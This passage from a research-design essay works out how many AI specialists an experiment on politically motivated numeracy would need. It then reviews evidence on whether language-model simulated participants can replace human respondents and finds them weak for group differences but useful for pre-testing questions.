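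Recruiting 3,100 specialists is probably unrealistic. About 39% of Danish councillors answered the survey sent to them, and at that rate the researchers would have to invite about 8,000 people. One forecasting survey reached more than 1,000 AI researchers, so recruiting 784 specialists across all the professions may be possible. There are probably too few regulators and outside evaluators to study either group separately.

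Specialists also vary less in numeracy than the public does. If their scores are half as spread out and the effect of numeracy is linear, a 20-point difference in the public becomes a 10-point difference among specialists, and detecting it takes four times as many people. Using each person's full score instead of a median split would cut the required number by about a third.

The experiment would need even fewer people if each person read several tables. The figures below assume that half of each person's tables are welcome, that any two of a person's answers correlate at 0.2, and that the size of the bias varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points.

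| Tables per person | People to detect 20 points | People to detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | about 3,100 |
| 2 | about 310 | about 1,260 |
| 6 | about 130 | about 500 |

Giving each person more tables cannot fully make up for having too few people, as Brandt pointed out about the study of 66 students. On these assumptions, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 130 people even if each read an unlimited number of tables. People may also improve with practice or guess the experiment's purpose, so each person should get the tables in a random order, and the researchers should check whether the results are similar when they use only the first table each person read.

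Having five hundred specialists read six tables each would be difficult to arrange but not unreasonable. The full comparison with the neutral topic would roughly double both the number of specialists and the number of tables each reads, so it is better left to the general sample.

### Whether language models could stand in for people

Simulated participants would cost far less than specialists. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested whether models respond to the same pressures as people. They gave ten models from five families the original texts and questions from four American studies of political motivated reasoning, which had 8,558 participants in total. Some texts encouraged party loyalty, for example by telling readers they would have to justify their party affiliation, and others encouraged accuracy. The models gave at least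 44 answers for each version, except where they declined to answer.

Pate and colleagues then used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, to compare the average answers of models and people. Tau is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Only three models answered often enough to be compared on all four studies.

| Topics | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
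|---|---|---|---|
| A 2007 energy law | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.31 |
| Oil drilling and the DREAM Act | −0.26 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Tax cuts and the Student Success Act | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Across all ten models, 3 of the 22 correlations were statistically significant, and the highest was 0.53. Each study had only 12 to 26 versions, so a moderate correlation could easily fail to reach significance, but no model matched people consistently. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined too often to be included in these comparisons.

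None of the four studies used the numeracy task, so the results do not show how models would handle Kahan's table. Most of the models were also small or old. In the main test, Pate and colleagues did not give the models a political identity, so they had no assigned party to favor. Giving some of the models demographic profiles in the fracking study did not produce the human pattern either. However, other researchers have reported something like motivated reasoning in models told to play a particular kind of person.

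Language models predict average effects better than they predict how effects differ between groups, and motivated numeracy is a claim that an effect differs between groups. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the average effects in a large set of survey experiments, but correlated poorly with differences in those effects between demographic groups. Models can also produce false positives. In one comparison described in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Simulated participants could therefore easily show an interaction that does not exist in people.

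Detailed profiles do not solve this. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built simulated copies of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, including tests of reasoning. In 19 new studies, the copies' answers correlated with those of the real people at only 0.20 on average. The copies also showed more knowledge and better quantitative intuition than the real people, so a copy of someone with poor numeracy would probably interpret the table more accurately than that person would.

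Peng and colleagues also found that the copies reproduced a well-known psychological effect in its classic form but not in a new experiment, probably because the models' training data described the classic one. Kahan's result is also famous, so a model could reproduce it from training data even though most later teams did not find it in people.

Simulated opinion polls have similar faults. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that they estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. In this experiment, an exaggerated difference between developers and their critics would look like bias.

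Hullman and colleagues favour combining a human sample with model predictions and using the human answers to correct the models' errors. This can reduce the number of people needed by at most roughly the square of the correlation between the models' predictions and individuals' answers. With a correlation of 0.20, a sample of 3,100 would shrink by at most about 4%, or 125 people.

Models could be more useful for preparing the experiment. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before a survey in the Baltimore area began. The model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well (a correlation of 0.71), which can help researchers spot questions that nearly everyone will answer the same way. It could not predict which questions would divide conservatives from liberals (a correlation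 of 0.08), but the questions were mostly local ones on which the two groups hardly differed. Researchers could use models to discard unsuitable claims and find ambiguous wording before taking up any specialist's time.
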